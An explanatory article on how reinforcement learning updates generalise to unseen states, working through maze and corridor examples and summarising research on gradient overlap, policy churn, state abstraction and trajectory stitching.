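# How reinforcing good actions generalises to unseen states, and when it fails

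## Policies, values and unseen states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At every step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Engineers have used it to play Go and Atari games, control robots and adjust language models.

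Most environments have far more states than an agent can visit during training. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) lists this incomplete exploration among the root problems that limit generalisation. Machado warns in lecture slides for a University of Alberta course that an agent might never see the same state twice. A trained agent's behaviour in a new state therefore depends on how the effects of past rewards carry over from the states where it earned them.

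### A maze with numbers

A very small maze is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

```
      T  (+5)
      |
      N
      |
S --- J --- C --- X  (+1)
```

The agent starts in S and can try to move north, south, east or west. Moving into a wall leaves it where it was. Entering the exit X gives a reward of 1, and entering the treasure room T gives a reward of 5. Both end the episode (one run from start to finish). All other steps give 0.

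The agent's *policy*, written π(a|s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the run from S through J and C to X earns rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. Discounting makes a short route better than a long one. Murphy (2025) works through a similar corridor in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* and points out that with γ = 1 every action is equally good, because the agent can always reach the goal later.

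The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards. Under the policy "always go east", the agent earns 1 at once from C, so V(C) = 1. J is one step further back, so V(J) = 0.9, and V(S) = 0.81. If the agent steps west from J, it lands in S and then heads east again, so Q(J, west) = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The *advantage* of an action is Q minus V, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Going west from J has an advantage of 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171. Going east has an advantage of 0 because the policy always takes that action.

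If the agent goes north from J, it arrives in N, where the policy keeps moving it east into a wall, so it never leaves. Q(J, north) is therefore 0 and the advantage is −0.9, even though the largest reward in the maze is one step beyond N. The table compares the values under "always go east" with the values under the best possible policy, written V*.

| Cell | V, always east | V*, best policy |
|---|---|---|
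| S | 0.81 | 4.05 |
| J | 0.90 | 4.50 |
| C | 1.00 | 4.05 |
| N | 0 | 5.00 |

Even in C, one step from the exit, the best move is to turn round. N is worth 0 or 5, depending on which policy the agent follows from there. If we say that a state the agent has never visited has "high value", we must mean the value in the right-hand column. A good policy could obtain a high return from that state, though the agent's current policy might not.

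### How rewards change policies and value estimates

A *policy gradient* method works on the policy directly. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, and after the agent takes action a in state s the method shifts them so as to make that action more or less likely:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\hat{A}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$$

Here η is a step size and Â is an estimate of the advantage. Suppose an early policy leaves J to the east half the time and to the west half the time, and goes east everywhere else. V(J) is then about 0.76, and the advantages of east and west are about +0.14 and −0.14. If the policy keeps one preference number for each of the two actions and converts them into probabilities with a softmax, one update with η = 1 after a step east raises the probability of east from 0.50 to about 0.54. REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, uses the observed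 return in place of the advantage, which can reinforce poor actions. Stanford's lecture slides *Policy Gradients* give the example of a simulated humanoid that is rewarded for forward speed. Falling forwards earns some reward, so the update reinforces falling. Subtracting the average reward makes the update discourage falling when it earns less than average. The slides also stress that the basic method learns only from data collected by the current policy. An agent that has settled on going east therefore gets no further evidence about anywhere else.

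The estimate of the advantage usually comes from a *critic*, a network with parameters w that learns to estimate values. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it supplies the number

$$\delta = r + \gamma V_w(s') - V_w(s)$$

which stands in for the advantage in the policy's update. The critic learns from the same number, through w ← w + ηδ∇V_w(s). With correct estimates for the wavering policy above, a step east from J gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.76 = +0.14. The critic only judges. When the finished agent acts, the policy alone picks the action, and one can throw the critic away. Q-learning, the other large family of methods, has no separate policy: the agent takes whichever action has the highest estimated Q, so a sufficiently wrong estimate turns straight into a wrong action.

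*Monte Carlo learning* estimates values from complete returns. The agent finishes the episode, looks at the return G that followed each state, and moves its estimate part of the way there:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[G - V(s)]$$

If every estimate starts at 0 and η is 0.5, one run from S to X changes the estimates for S, J and C to 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5, each half of the return the agent received from that state. The method needs no assumptions about the states in between, but it can update the estimates only after the episode ends, and they are noisy when chance affects many of the rewards along the way.

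*Temporal-difference learning* does not wait. It replaces the full return with the next reward plus the current estimate for the next state:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)]$$

After the same first run, only the estimate for C has changed, to 0.5, because the updates for S and J each used the next cell's estimate, which was still 0. J's estimate rises to 0.225 on the second run, and S's to about 0.1 on the third. Values spread backward in the same way in Murphy's corridor, which uses Q-learning with a step size of 1. Starting with the cell nearest the goal, the three cells before it reach 1, 0.9 and 0.81 in three successive episodes. The method learns at every step and with less noise, but it updates its estimates using other estimates, including wrong ones. Q-learning uses the highest estimate over all actions in the next state, so in the maze an update for the step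 from S to J can use an untested estimate for going north from J, which the agent has never tried.

### Three kinds of unseen state

N is a state off the agent's usual trajectories, which the agent could reach from S in two moves but never does. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call a state off-policy if some policy reaches it but the agent's own policy does not. They caution that anyone testing a finished agent without its training records cannot assume such a state is unseen, because the agent may have visited it early in training.

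A *held-out level* is a different case because no sequence of moves leads there from the training maze. It might be a second maze with the exit to the west, or the same maze with red walls instead of grey. Researchers usually model this setting as a contextual Markov decision process. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) divides each state into an underlying state (which cell the agent is in) and a context (which maze it is in). The context stays fixed for the whole episode. The agent trains on one set of contexts and is tested on another, with no practice in the test set.

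The standard score for this setting is the *generalisation gap*, which *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines as the return in the training contexts minus the return in the test contexts:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

An agent that averages a return of 0.81 in its training mazes and 0.30 in new ones has a gap of 0.51. An agent that stands still in every maze has a gap of 0, so the gap means little without the test return. It also gives no information about N, because N belongs to the training maze.

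An unreachable state can look almost identical to a familiar one. Witty and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q, on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player earns reward for each line segment crossed for the first time. They then started the agent with one segment already filled in, a position that no play from the normal start could produce. This left the agent at least as close to finishing the level, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude. *Explore-Go* (2024) describes how such failures can arise. A policy trained on only some cells of a coloured grid can exploit correlations that hold in those cells, and is then unlikely to cope with the missing cells, let alone a background colour absent from training.

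The remaining kind is a *familiar state paired with a new goal*. It arises when the policy takes a goal g as a further input, π(a|s, g), and the reward depends on reaching g. Suppose that in a different training run, half the episodes start in S with the goal X, and the other half start in C with the goal T. The agent has often been in S and has often reached T, but it has never been given the goal T while in S. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) treats such pairs as a test of combinatorial generalisation, and identifies this with stitching, which means combining parts of separate experiences into a route never taken as a whole. Here, the agent would combine S to J from one kind of episode with J to T from the other.

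### Acting well there, and going there

Two questions about unseen states are easily confused: whether the agent will act well once it is in one, and whether it will head for one without having been there before.

To see them come apart, let the agent see the four neighbouring cells, and let the cells that give reward have a green floor. The agent has trained until it reliably walks from S to X, and it has never entered N. At least two policies fit this history perfectly. One goes east everywhere. The other steps onto a green neighbour if there is one and otherwise goes east. Both earn 0.81 in training, so the rewards cannot tell them apart. Put each of them in N, though, and the first pushes at the wall for ever while the second steps north and collects 5. (Which of several cues a policy has picked up matters again when the cue and the designer's purpose separate, a failure that researchers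 call goal misgeneralisation.)

So the green-seeking policy acts well in N, but it will never go there. J has no green neighbour, and the policy continues east, missing a reward five times as large as the one it gets.

The opposite combination is also possible: an agent can head for a high-value state it has never visited, then fail to obtain that value. Suppose a Q-learning agent's network estimates the value of going north from J at 1.2, and correctly estimates the value of going east at 0.9. The agent goes north at the first opportunity. If its highest estimate in N is for going east, it stays there, blocked by the wall, and its return from S drops from 0.81 to 0 unless further training corrects this.

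Whether the agent's value estimates are right is a third question. *Action generalisation* means choosing good actions in unseen states, and *value generalisation* means estimating the expected return there correctly. Witty and colleagues measure action generalisation by the reward the agent goes on to collect from a state, and value generalisation by the error of its value estimate against the return its own policy actually gets. In N, the always-east policy fails completely, so a critic that assigns it 0 makes no error. The green-seeking policy acts correctly in N, but a critic that assigns it 1, because green floors have always been worth 1 before, is off by 4.

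### Why a lookup table cannot answer either question

The simplest way to store what an agent has learned is a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. Each update changes only the entry for the pair the agent has just tried. If all entries start at 0 and the agent never enters N, its four entries for N stay at 0 whatever it learns elsewhere, so the four actions there are tied. The entry for going north from J also stays at 0, below the 0.9 for going east, so the agent does not go north. If every entry had started at 10, the agent would soon have tried going north, but because of the starting value rather than any reward.

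A table of action preferences does little better. When the agent is rewarded for leaving J to the east, the softmax also makes north less likely, whatever lies there, because the probabilities must sum to 1. The row for N does not change.

artint.info's *RL with Generalization*, a section of an online textbook, describes the tabular method SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, as a learner that memorises but does not generalise. Memorising can be enough. Murphy notes that tabular Q-learning converges to the correct values, given suitably shrinking step sizes, if the agent visits every pair of state and action infinitely often, and in a maze of six cells a little random exploration would soon turn up the treasure. As Witty and colleagues remark, most observers would not say that such an agent generalises. It has been everywhere.

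The alternative is function approximation, in which a formula, usually a neural network, computes the values or action probabilities from features of the state, using parameters that all states share. This can be expected to help because closely related states and actions tend to have similar features (Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues, 2024, *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*). The simplest case has one feature and one parameter. Let x be 1 if a neighbouring cell is green and 0 otherwise, and let the estimated value of a state be w times x, with w starting at 0. The agent steps from C to X, receives a reward of 1, and a temporal-difference update with η = 0.5 raises w to 0.5. The estimate for C is now 0.5, as it would be in a table. But N also has a green neighbour, so its estimate is now 0.5 too, even though the agent has never been near it.

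A policy with shared parameters changes in the same way. If one parameter controls the preference for stepping onto green, every rewarded step from C into X raises that parameter, which also raises the probability of going north in N.

The change may not be an improvement. More runs to X will move the estimate for N towards 1, but the true value of N is 5 under the best policy and 0 under "always go east". In a deep network, training also shapes the features, so nobody decides beforehand which states will count as alike. Kang observes in course slides on estimating values that updating a single state then affects the values of many others, which makes learning potentially more powerful but also harder to manage and understand.

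## Working out what one reinforcement does to an unseen state

One can calculate how a single policy gradient update will change the policy in a state the agent has never visited. After action a in state s, the update shifts the parameters by η Â(s, a) ∇log π(a|s). If the step is small, any smooth function of the parameters changes by about the dot product of its own gradient with that shift. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.) Take as that function the log-probability of some action a′ in some other state s′, which here need not be the next state:

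$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(a'|s') \approx \eta\,\hat{A}(s,a)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a'|s') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$$

So the effect is the step size times the advantage times the dot product of the two gradients, which we call the *overlap*. When the advantage is positive, a positive overlap makes a′ more likely in s′, a negative overlap makes it less likely, and zero overlap leaves its probability unchanged. None of these factors depends on whether a′ is a good action in s′.

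### An example with three parameters

Suppose an agent in a corridor can go left or right, and its policy is

$$\pi_\theta(\text{right}|s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot\varphi(s)}}$$

where φ(s) lists three features of the state. The exit feature is 1 if the exit lies to the right, −1 if it lies to the left and 0 if it is out of sight. The lamp feature is 1 for a green lamp, which means that the door on the right is open, −1 for a red lamp, which means that it is shut, and 0 if there is no lamp. The wall feature is 1 for red walls and 0 for grey ones. All three parameters start at 0, so the agent goes right half the time everywhere.

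The agent is between grey walls, with the exit to the right and a green lamp, so φ(s) = (1, 1, 0). It goes right, and the advantage is 2. The gradient of log π(right|s) is (1 − π(right|s)) φ(s), which is ½φ(s) here because π(right|s) is currently ½. With η = 1, the parameters change by 1 × 2 × ½ × (1, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 0).

| State | Features | Dot product with (1, 1, 0) | Probability of right, before | After |
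|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visited: exit right, green lamp, grey walls | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Exit right, no lamp, red walls | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Exit hidden, no lamp, red walls | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Exit left, no lamp, red walls | (−1, 0, 1) | −1 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The agent has never seen a red wall, but one reward has changed its behaviour in two of the three red-walled states. When the exit is on the left, it now goes left 73% of the time, although it has never been rewarded for going left.

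The formula is a first-order approximation, so it is inaccurate for a step this large. For the visited state, it predicts that the log-probability rises by 1, which would put the probability above 1. The actual rise is 0.57. With η = 0.1, the predicted rise is 0.100 and the actual rise is 0.095.

The size of the update is also proportional to 1 − π(right|s). Once the agent goes right 99% of the time in the visited state, another reward with the same advantage moves the parameters only a fiftieth as far as the first one did. Further rewards for an action that the policy already takes almost every time therefore hardly change what it does in other states.

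With more than two actions, the overlap splits into a factor for the states and a factor for the actions. If each action has its own weights and all four moves in a maze are equally likely, the dot product of the two states' features is multiplied by 0.75 for the reinforced action and by −0.25 for each of the others. Rewarding a step east therefore makes east more likely, and north, south and west less likely, in states with similar features.

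### When the effect is an improvement

The update helps in an unseen state only if the network's gradients at the reinforced state and the unseen one overlap, the same action is good in both states, the advantage estimate has the right sign, and other updates don't cancel the effect. The corridor is simple enough that we can break these conditions one at a time.

The state with the hidden exit has no overlap with the visited one, so the probability there stays at 0.50. In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) call the influence of one state's update on other states *interference*, and point out that generalisation to new observations is impossible without it. But networks with a lot of interference may still extrapolate wrongly, according to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022).

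Now put a pit between the agent and the exit in the red-walled state where the exit lies to the right. None of the three features registers pits, so the update still raises the probability of going right to 0.73. The chance of the correct move, left, has dropped from 0.50 to 0.27. (Where the opposite action is good, as with the exit on the left, it takes a negative overlap to produce the right change.)

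A wrong advantage estimate spreads in the same way. Suppose going right earned a return of 5 where the policy's average is 3, but the critic estimates the average as 7. The estimated advantage is then −2 instead of 2, and the parameters move to (−1, −1, 0). The probability of going right falls to 0.12 in the visited state and to 0.27 in the red-walled state with the exit on the right. The agent may correct the error in the visited state by going back and collecting more returns. In a state it never visits, the error can only be corrected by updates from other states that overlap with it.

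The example of cancellation starts again from the correct update, with the parameters at (1, 1, 0). The agent next meets a grey-walled state with the exit on the right and a red lamp, φ = (1, −1, 0). The door is shut, so the way out is to the left. The agent goes left with an advantage of 2, and the parameters move by (−1, 1, 0) to (0, 2, 0). The agent now acts well in both visited states, going right with probability 0.88 under the green lamp and left with probability 0.88 under the red one. But in the red-walled state with the exit on the right, the probability of going right has fallen from 0.73 back to 0.50, because the lamp predicts the rewarded action in both visited states and the exit feature's weight has dropped to 0. How much of one reward's effect lasts therefore depends on which other states the agent trains on.

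### Why the overlap changes during training

The features in the corridor are fixed, but a deep network learns its features, so the overlap between two states depends on the current parameters. A network with one hidden unit shows this. Let the input be (1, 0) in one state and (0, 1) in another, which have nothing in common, and let the score for going right be v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). The dot product of the two states' gradients is then w₁w₂. If earlier training has left both weights at 1, reinforcing right in one state also makes it more likely in the other. If the weights are 1 and −1, it becomes less likely there, and if either weight is 0, the other state is unaffected.

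To follow such changes in large networks, Lyle and colleagues took a set of states and performed one optimisation step on each, always starting from the same parameters. They recorded how much each step changed the prediction for every state in the set, which gave them a matrix. For a lookup table, only the diagonal is non-zero and the matrix has full rank, while for a network with a single parameter the rank is one. They call an approximate version of the rank the *update rank*, and read a low value as a sign that updates carry over between states and a high value as a sign of memorising.

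They then trained agents on ten levels each of games from ProcGen, a suite of 16 video games with program-generated levels. Early in training, the policy networks had the lowest update rank and a critic with a separate network had the highest, but the policies' rank later exceeded that critic's. Temporal-difference learning tends to reduce overlap. If update rank is a reasonable proxy for overlap, a reward early in training affects the policy in more of the other states than a later one does. The measurement covers only states from the training levels, so it is only indirect evidence about unseen levels.

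More overlap is not automatically better, even for states that look alike. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, define interference between two states as the dot product of the gradients of their losses, which for value estimates is

$$\rho = \delta_s\,\delta_{s'}\;\nabla V(s)\cdot\nabla V(s')$$

where δ is the error in each estimate. Neighbouring states usually have similar gradients. If the estimate is too high in one and too low in the other, though, correcting the first makes the second worse. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, networks that combined strong overlap with frequent changes in the sign of the error from one step to the next scored much worse than the rest. This is the value-learning counterpart of rewarding an action in one state when its neighbour needs a different one.

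Bengio and colleagues also had agents uncover a hidden picture piece by piece through an 8 × 8 pixel window and name what it showed, then tested them on pictures they had not seen in training. For agents trained with REINFORCE on a given number of pictures, overlap did not correlate strongly with the generalisation gap, except in one setting with 100 pictures, where more overlap went with a smaller gap (r = −0.60). More overlap also went with a smaller gap for value-based agents with enough data, but with a larger gap for ordinary image classifiers. In these results, the amount of overlap alone is little help in predicting how a policy will generalise.

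### How quickly other updates overwrite the effect

A training run consists of many thousands of updates, and each may change the policy in states outside its batch. Researchers call these side effects *policy churn*.

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often updates changed the action with the highest estimated value in Q-learning agents playing Atari games. One update on a batch of 32 transitions changed this action in about 9% of the states they sampled from the agent's memory of past play. For a second agent, with a different network, optimiser and batch size, the figure was about 6%. At a rate of 10%, a full run of ten million updates switches the preferred action about a million times per state. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes for the preferred action to change in 10% of states, and the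 median guess was 1,000.

They then removed possible causes one by one. Churn stayed at a similar level when they fixed the distribution of training data or replaced the moving targets of temporal-difference learning with observed returns. It dropped sharply when they replaced deep learning with a linear function of frozen features. In their explanation, churn requires both noisy updates and a network in which every update can affect every state. Churn was also lower in states where the gap between the best and second-best actions was wider.

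Much of this switching is harmless. In Pong, about 5% of preferred actions still changed per update late in training, when the agent's play was arguably optimal, because in many positions the choice of action makes no difference. The measurements come from states the agent had visited, and from agents that switch actions as soon as one action's estimated value exceeds another's. A policy that outputs probabilities may change more smoothly, though Schaul and colleagues mention a preliminary result that hints at high churn in some actor-critic agents, which learn both a policy and a value estimate. Still, a single reward's effect on an unseen state is unlikely to last unless many other updates have a similar effect.

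Policy gradient methods have churn too. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the most common of them, limits how far an update may change the probability of each sampled action, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, point out that this limit covers only the states in the current batch. In any other state, the changes can accumulate unchecked. For example, ten successive rises of 5% multiply an action's probability by 1.63.

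To reduce churn, CHAIN draws a second batch of states at each update and penalises any change in the network's outputs on those states. It raised PPO's returns in most simulated robot tasks, especially with large networks, which churn more. With networks four times the usual width, CHAIN raised the average return after ten million steps from 3,014 to 4,917 on a four-legged robot and from 2,998 to 4,831 on a humanoid.

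However, these returns are from the training tasks. Tang and Berseth note that the penalty pushes the overlap towards zero, and in the corridor zero overlap would have left every red-walled state at 0.50. The penalty might help in unseen states by removing noise, or hurt by blocking useful changes, and their experiments don't show which. They also see it as an advantage that the penalty keeps the matrix of overlaps from falling to a low rank, which other work has linked to a network losing its ability to learn. But Lyle and colleagues treat low rank in a closely related matrix as a sign of generalisation. Neither paper tests these two interpretations against each other.

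### Which states should share an update

Ideally, two states would overlap strongly if and only if the same behaviour is best in both. Similar appearance and similar value are both poor guides to whether it is. In the six-cell maze, S and C both have a value of 4.05 under the best policy, but the best move is east from S and west from C. If the network's features encoded only value, S and C would have the same features, and each reward for going east from S would also make the agent more likely to go east from C, away from the treasure. J and N have different values, 4.50 and 5.00, but the best move from both is north.

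A stricter rule, *bisimulation*, groups states only if their rewards match and their actions lead to matching states. This is safe but misses useful pairs. If a second maze differs from the first only in that its treasure is worth 50 instead of 5, the rule finds no match between the two, although the best move is the same in every cell.

A *policy similarity metric* compares behaviour directly. For a maze without randomness one can write it as

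$$d(s,u) = \mathbf{1}[\text{best actions in } s \text{ and } u \text{ differ}] + \gamma\, d(s^{+},u^{+})$$

where s⁺ and u⁺ are the states that follow when the agent acts in the best way. Every cell is at distance 0 from its counterpart in the maze with the richer treasure, and also from its counterpart in a copy with red walls. S and C are at distance 1, because their best moves differ and then both lead to J.

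The metric can also place two states far apart when they need the same move. Suppose a copy of the maze has the treasure south of J instead of north. The best first move from S is east in both mazes, but the next two moves differ, so with γ = 0.9 the distance between the two starting states is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. That is more than the distance between S and C, which need opposite first moves. A smaller γ in the metric gives more weight to the immediate move. Computing the metric also requires knowing the best actions, so it can shape a network's features only from training states that someone has already solved. The network must still generalise correctly to place a new state in the right group.

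### General policies for planning problems

Classical planning offers an unusually clear test because logicians have worked out exactly which states some networks can tell apart. A planning domain such as Blocksworld fixes the kinds of relation and action, for example that one block can lie on another. Each instance supplies its own blocks, starting position and goal. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025) trained policies on small instances from ten domains and tested them mostly on larger ones. They trained the Blocksworld policy on 4 to 7 blocks and tested it on 8 to 17. They trained the policy for Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, on up to 9 balls and tested it on 12 to 50.

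A problem with 17 blocks has actions that do not exist in a problem with 7, so a policy that chooses among named actions could not transfer. Ståhlberg and colleagues let the policy choose among the possible next states instead. A graph neural network computes a vector for every object by passing messages between related objects. It uses the same parameters for every occurrence of a given relation, so a reward for a good move among 5 blocks changes the parameters that later score moves among 17.

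They used two versions of training with a policy and a critic. The standard version samples one next state per update, and the all-actions version sums over every possible next state. The table gives the number of test instances solved when the agent always moved to the most probable next state it had not yet visited.

| Domain | Standard | All-actions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks, one tower | 23 of 23 | 23 of 23 |
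| Blocks, several towers | 26 of 26 | 26 of 26 |
| Delivery | 23 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Gripper | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Miconic (a lift) | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Visitall | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Grid | 10 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Logistics | 17 of 22 | 8 of 22 |
| Reward | 6 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Spanner | 18 of 22 | 15 of 22 |
| Total | 192 of 220 (87%) | 193 of 220 (88%) |

Barring visited states helps the agent somewhat, because it cannot go round in circles. When it instead sampled next states from the policy's probabilities, without that rule, it solved 179 and 173 instances.

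The failures have different causes. In Logistics, trucks and planes deliver packages to cities, and the network cannot compute whether the vehicle carrying a package is already in the package's destination city. Expressing that fact requires relating three objects at once, but this type of network is limited to what can be expressed in a logic with two variables and counting. It therefore represents some states that need different moves identically, and more reinforcement cannot separate them. When Ståhlberg and colleagues added the missing fact to the state description, the all-actions version solved 91% of the instances.

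To reach 100% they also had to change the objective. Penalising every step in training pushes the policy towards the shortest plan, but finding that plan in Logistics is NP-hard, so presumably no compact policy can do it in every instance. They instead rewarded reaching the goal without cycles. The resulting plans were 11% longer than the shortest ones on the 19 instances that an optimal planner solved in time.

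The Reward domain, where the agent collects rewards scattered over a grid, exposed another limit. The network has 30 rounds of message passing and cannot measure distances above 30, so the nearest reward may be too far away for it to detect. The failures in Spanner seem to come from poor value estimates. The domain contains dead ends, and Ståhlberg and colleagues suspect that training sampled too few of them for the critic to value them correctly. When an exact table of values replaced the critic, the policy solved every instance. Grid remains unsolved, though the researchers expect the remedies for Logistics to work there too.

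This is good evidence that ordinary policy gradient training can produce policies that still work on much larger problems, provided the state description contains the right distinctions. People supplied most of that description: the objects, the relations, the extra fact in Logistics, and a way to list the possible next states. The experiments did not test whether a network could discover such a description from pixels.

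### Fewer states to tell apart

A blunter way to make states share updates is to sort them into a small number of groups and learn one action rule per group. Overlap is then total within a group and absent between groups. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, call the groups *abstract states* and derive a bound on how much return an agent can lose by using them. In slightly simplified notation:

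$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{d}\Big(\|\varepsilon_r^{\text{group}}\|_d + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\|\varepsilon_p^{\text{group}}\|_d + \|\varepsilon_r^{\text{shift}}\|_d + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\|\varepsilon_p^{\text{shift}}\|_d\Big)$$

The left-hand side is the best policy's return in the test task minus the learned policy's return. The errors ε_r are in the rewards, and the errors ε_p are in the probabilities of moving between states. "Group" errors arise because states in the same group differ, and "shift" errors arise because the grouped versions of the training and test tasks differ. V_max is the largest possible value. The sum runs over two distributions d, which give how often the best policy and the learned policy visit each state during the test, so errors in rarely visited states add little to the sum.

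The bound is loose. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, an average "group" error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities allows a loss of 0.9, where the largest possible value is 10. It is useful because it shows a trade-off in the number of groups. More groups reduce the differences within each group, but they also make it more likely that the agent will enter a group in testing that it rarely visited in training. Mustakim and Lehnert find that this second risk grows with (n − 1)/(T + n − 1), for n groups and T training steps, if training and test visits are spread over the groups at random. After 1,000 steps, this expression is 0.007 for 8 groups and 0.50 for 1,000 groups.

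Mustakim and Lehnert illustrate the trade-off with the children's game of hot and cold. The agent moves on an endless grid and learns only whether its last move brought it closer to the goal ("warm") or further away ("cold"). Training episodes start within three steps of the goal, and test episodes start up to 50 steps away. The agent's abstract state is its last k moves and the feedback on them. For each such sequence, they computed how often each action was best by going through every possible case, so a shortage of training data could not affect the results.

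When the agent remembered only its last one or two moves, it made many mistakes because it could not work out the direction of the goal. It did much better when it remembered four. With more than four, it made more mistakes again, because the test produced long sequences of moves that had never occurred near the goal, and the agent then moved at random. Every position fifty steps from the goal is new to the agent, but with a short memory it recognises its recent moves from positions it has already visited.

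Mustakim and Lehnert's results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that a small, finite set of abstract states is necessary for generalising to more complex tasks. Their upper bound on the loss rises with the number of groups, but the loss itself may not. In the grid game, the long memories failed because the agent looked sequences up in a table, which gave it no help with sequences it hadn't seen. A neural network with the same long memory would share parameters between similar sequences and might ignore the older moves. They also chose the grouping by hand in both worked examples, and they leave the design of algorithms that learn a grouping to future research.

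## Choosing between learning good actions and learning expected values

Suppose an agent has recorded three episodes in an environment with five states, where later rewards count in full (γ = 1).

```
s2 → s3          return 10
s1 → s4          return 5
s1 → s2 → s5     return 1
```

The best route from s1 goes to s2 and then to s3, for a return of 10. The agent has taken both steps, but never one after the other. Whether it now prefers s2 or s4 depends on how its training method uses the three records.

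A plain policy gradient method uses only the return that followed each action. Moving from s1 to s4 earned 5 and moving from s1 to s2 earned 1, so with their average as the baseline the advantages are +2 and −2, and the update makes s4 more likely. Q-learning instead values the step to s2 by the highest action-value estimate in s2. With a step size of 1, that estimate is 10 after the first episode, so the step to s2 is worth 10. If the episodes had come in the opposite order, the agent would have needed to replay them once to get the same result. A critic that averages the observed behaviour gives s2 a value of 5.5, because the agent left s2 once for 10 and once for 1.

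| Method | Estimate for s1 → s4 | Estimate for s1 → s2 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed returns | 5 | 1 | s4 |
| Critic that averages behaviour | 5 | 5.5 | s2, barely |
| Q-learning | 5 | 10 | s2 |

One more run from s2 to s5 would lower the critic's average for s2 to 4, and the critic would then rank s4 higher. Q-learning's estimate for s2 stays at 10 however often the agent chooses a worse action there. But taking the highest estimate also favours estimates that are too high by chance.

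The observed return of 1 is a valid sample of the return from going to s2 and then following the current policy. If the policy leaves s2 for s3 with probability p, the step to s2 is worth 10p + (1 − p) on average, which exceeds 5 once p is above 4/9. So a policy gradient agent has to get better at acting in s2 before going there looks worthwhile.

It can do so if it keeps collecting episodes. If the policy is a table of preferences that all start equal, applying the updates from all three episodes with η = 0.1 makes the agent go from s1 to s4 about 60% of the time. The same updates also make it go from s2 to s3 about 71% of the time, so going to s2 is already worth 7.4. The 40% of episodes from s1 that still pass through s2 will soon reverse the preference for s4. With η = 1, the agent goes to s4 98% of the time after the first round, and only about one episode in 56 passes through s2, so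 the correction takes much longer. The correction never happens if the agent only ever has the three recorded episodes to learn from.

### Steps the agent has never taken

Q-learning found the better route without guessing because the agent had itself stepped from s1 to s2. But the agent might also visit a state s6 and never try an action there that leads to s2. A table would leave the entry for that action at its starting value, and a network would change the estimate only through overlap with actions the agent has tried. The same is true of a policy network. Q-learning therefore has no built-in advantage over a policy gradient method here, because both have to generalise to a state-action pair they have never seen.

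A critic that estimates V rather than Q does slightly better, because V(s2) is the same however the agent reaches s2. As soon as the agent tries the step from s6, the critic supplies the advantage γV(s2) − V(s6), even if the agent then ruins the episode by going to s5. But someone or something must first take that step or predict where it leads.

### Stitching as generalisation to new pairs

The route from s1 to s3 is an example of stitching. People use the word for several abilities, and Ghugare and colleagues distinguish three of them: finding a short route that is rare in the data, improving on the policies that collected the data, and connecting a start to a goal when none of those policies would ever go from one to the other. They focus on the third because it is still needed no matter how much data the same policies collect.

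The counterexample has five numbered states. One policy always travels from 2 through 3 to 5, and another always travels from 1 through 3 to 4. State 4 is two steps from state 2, but no episode contains both, however many episodes the two policies generate. A policy trained on the merged data to copy the actions in each state, in the proportions in which they occur, leaves 3 for 4 half the time, so it reaches 4 in half of its runs from 2. This merged policy visits every state as often as the two original policies did between them, but it produces a start-goal pair that neither of them did.

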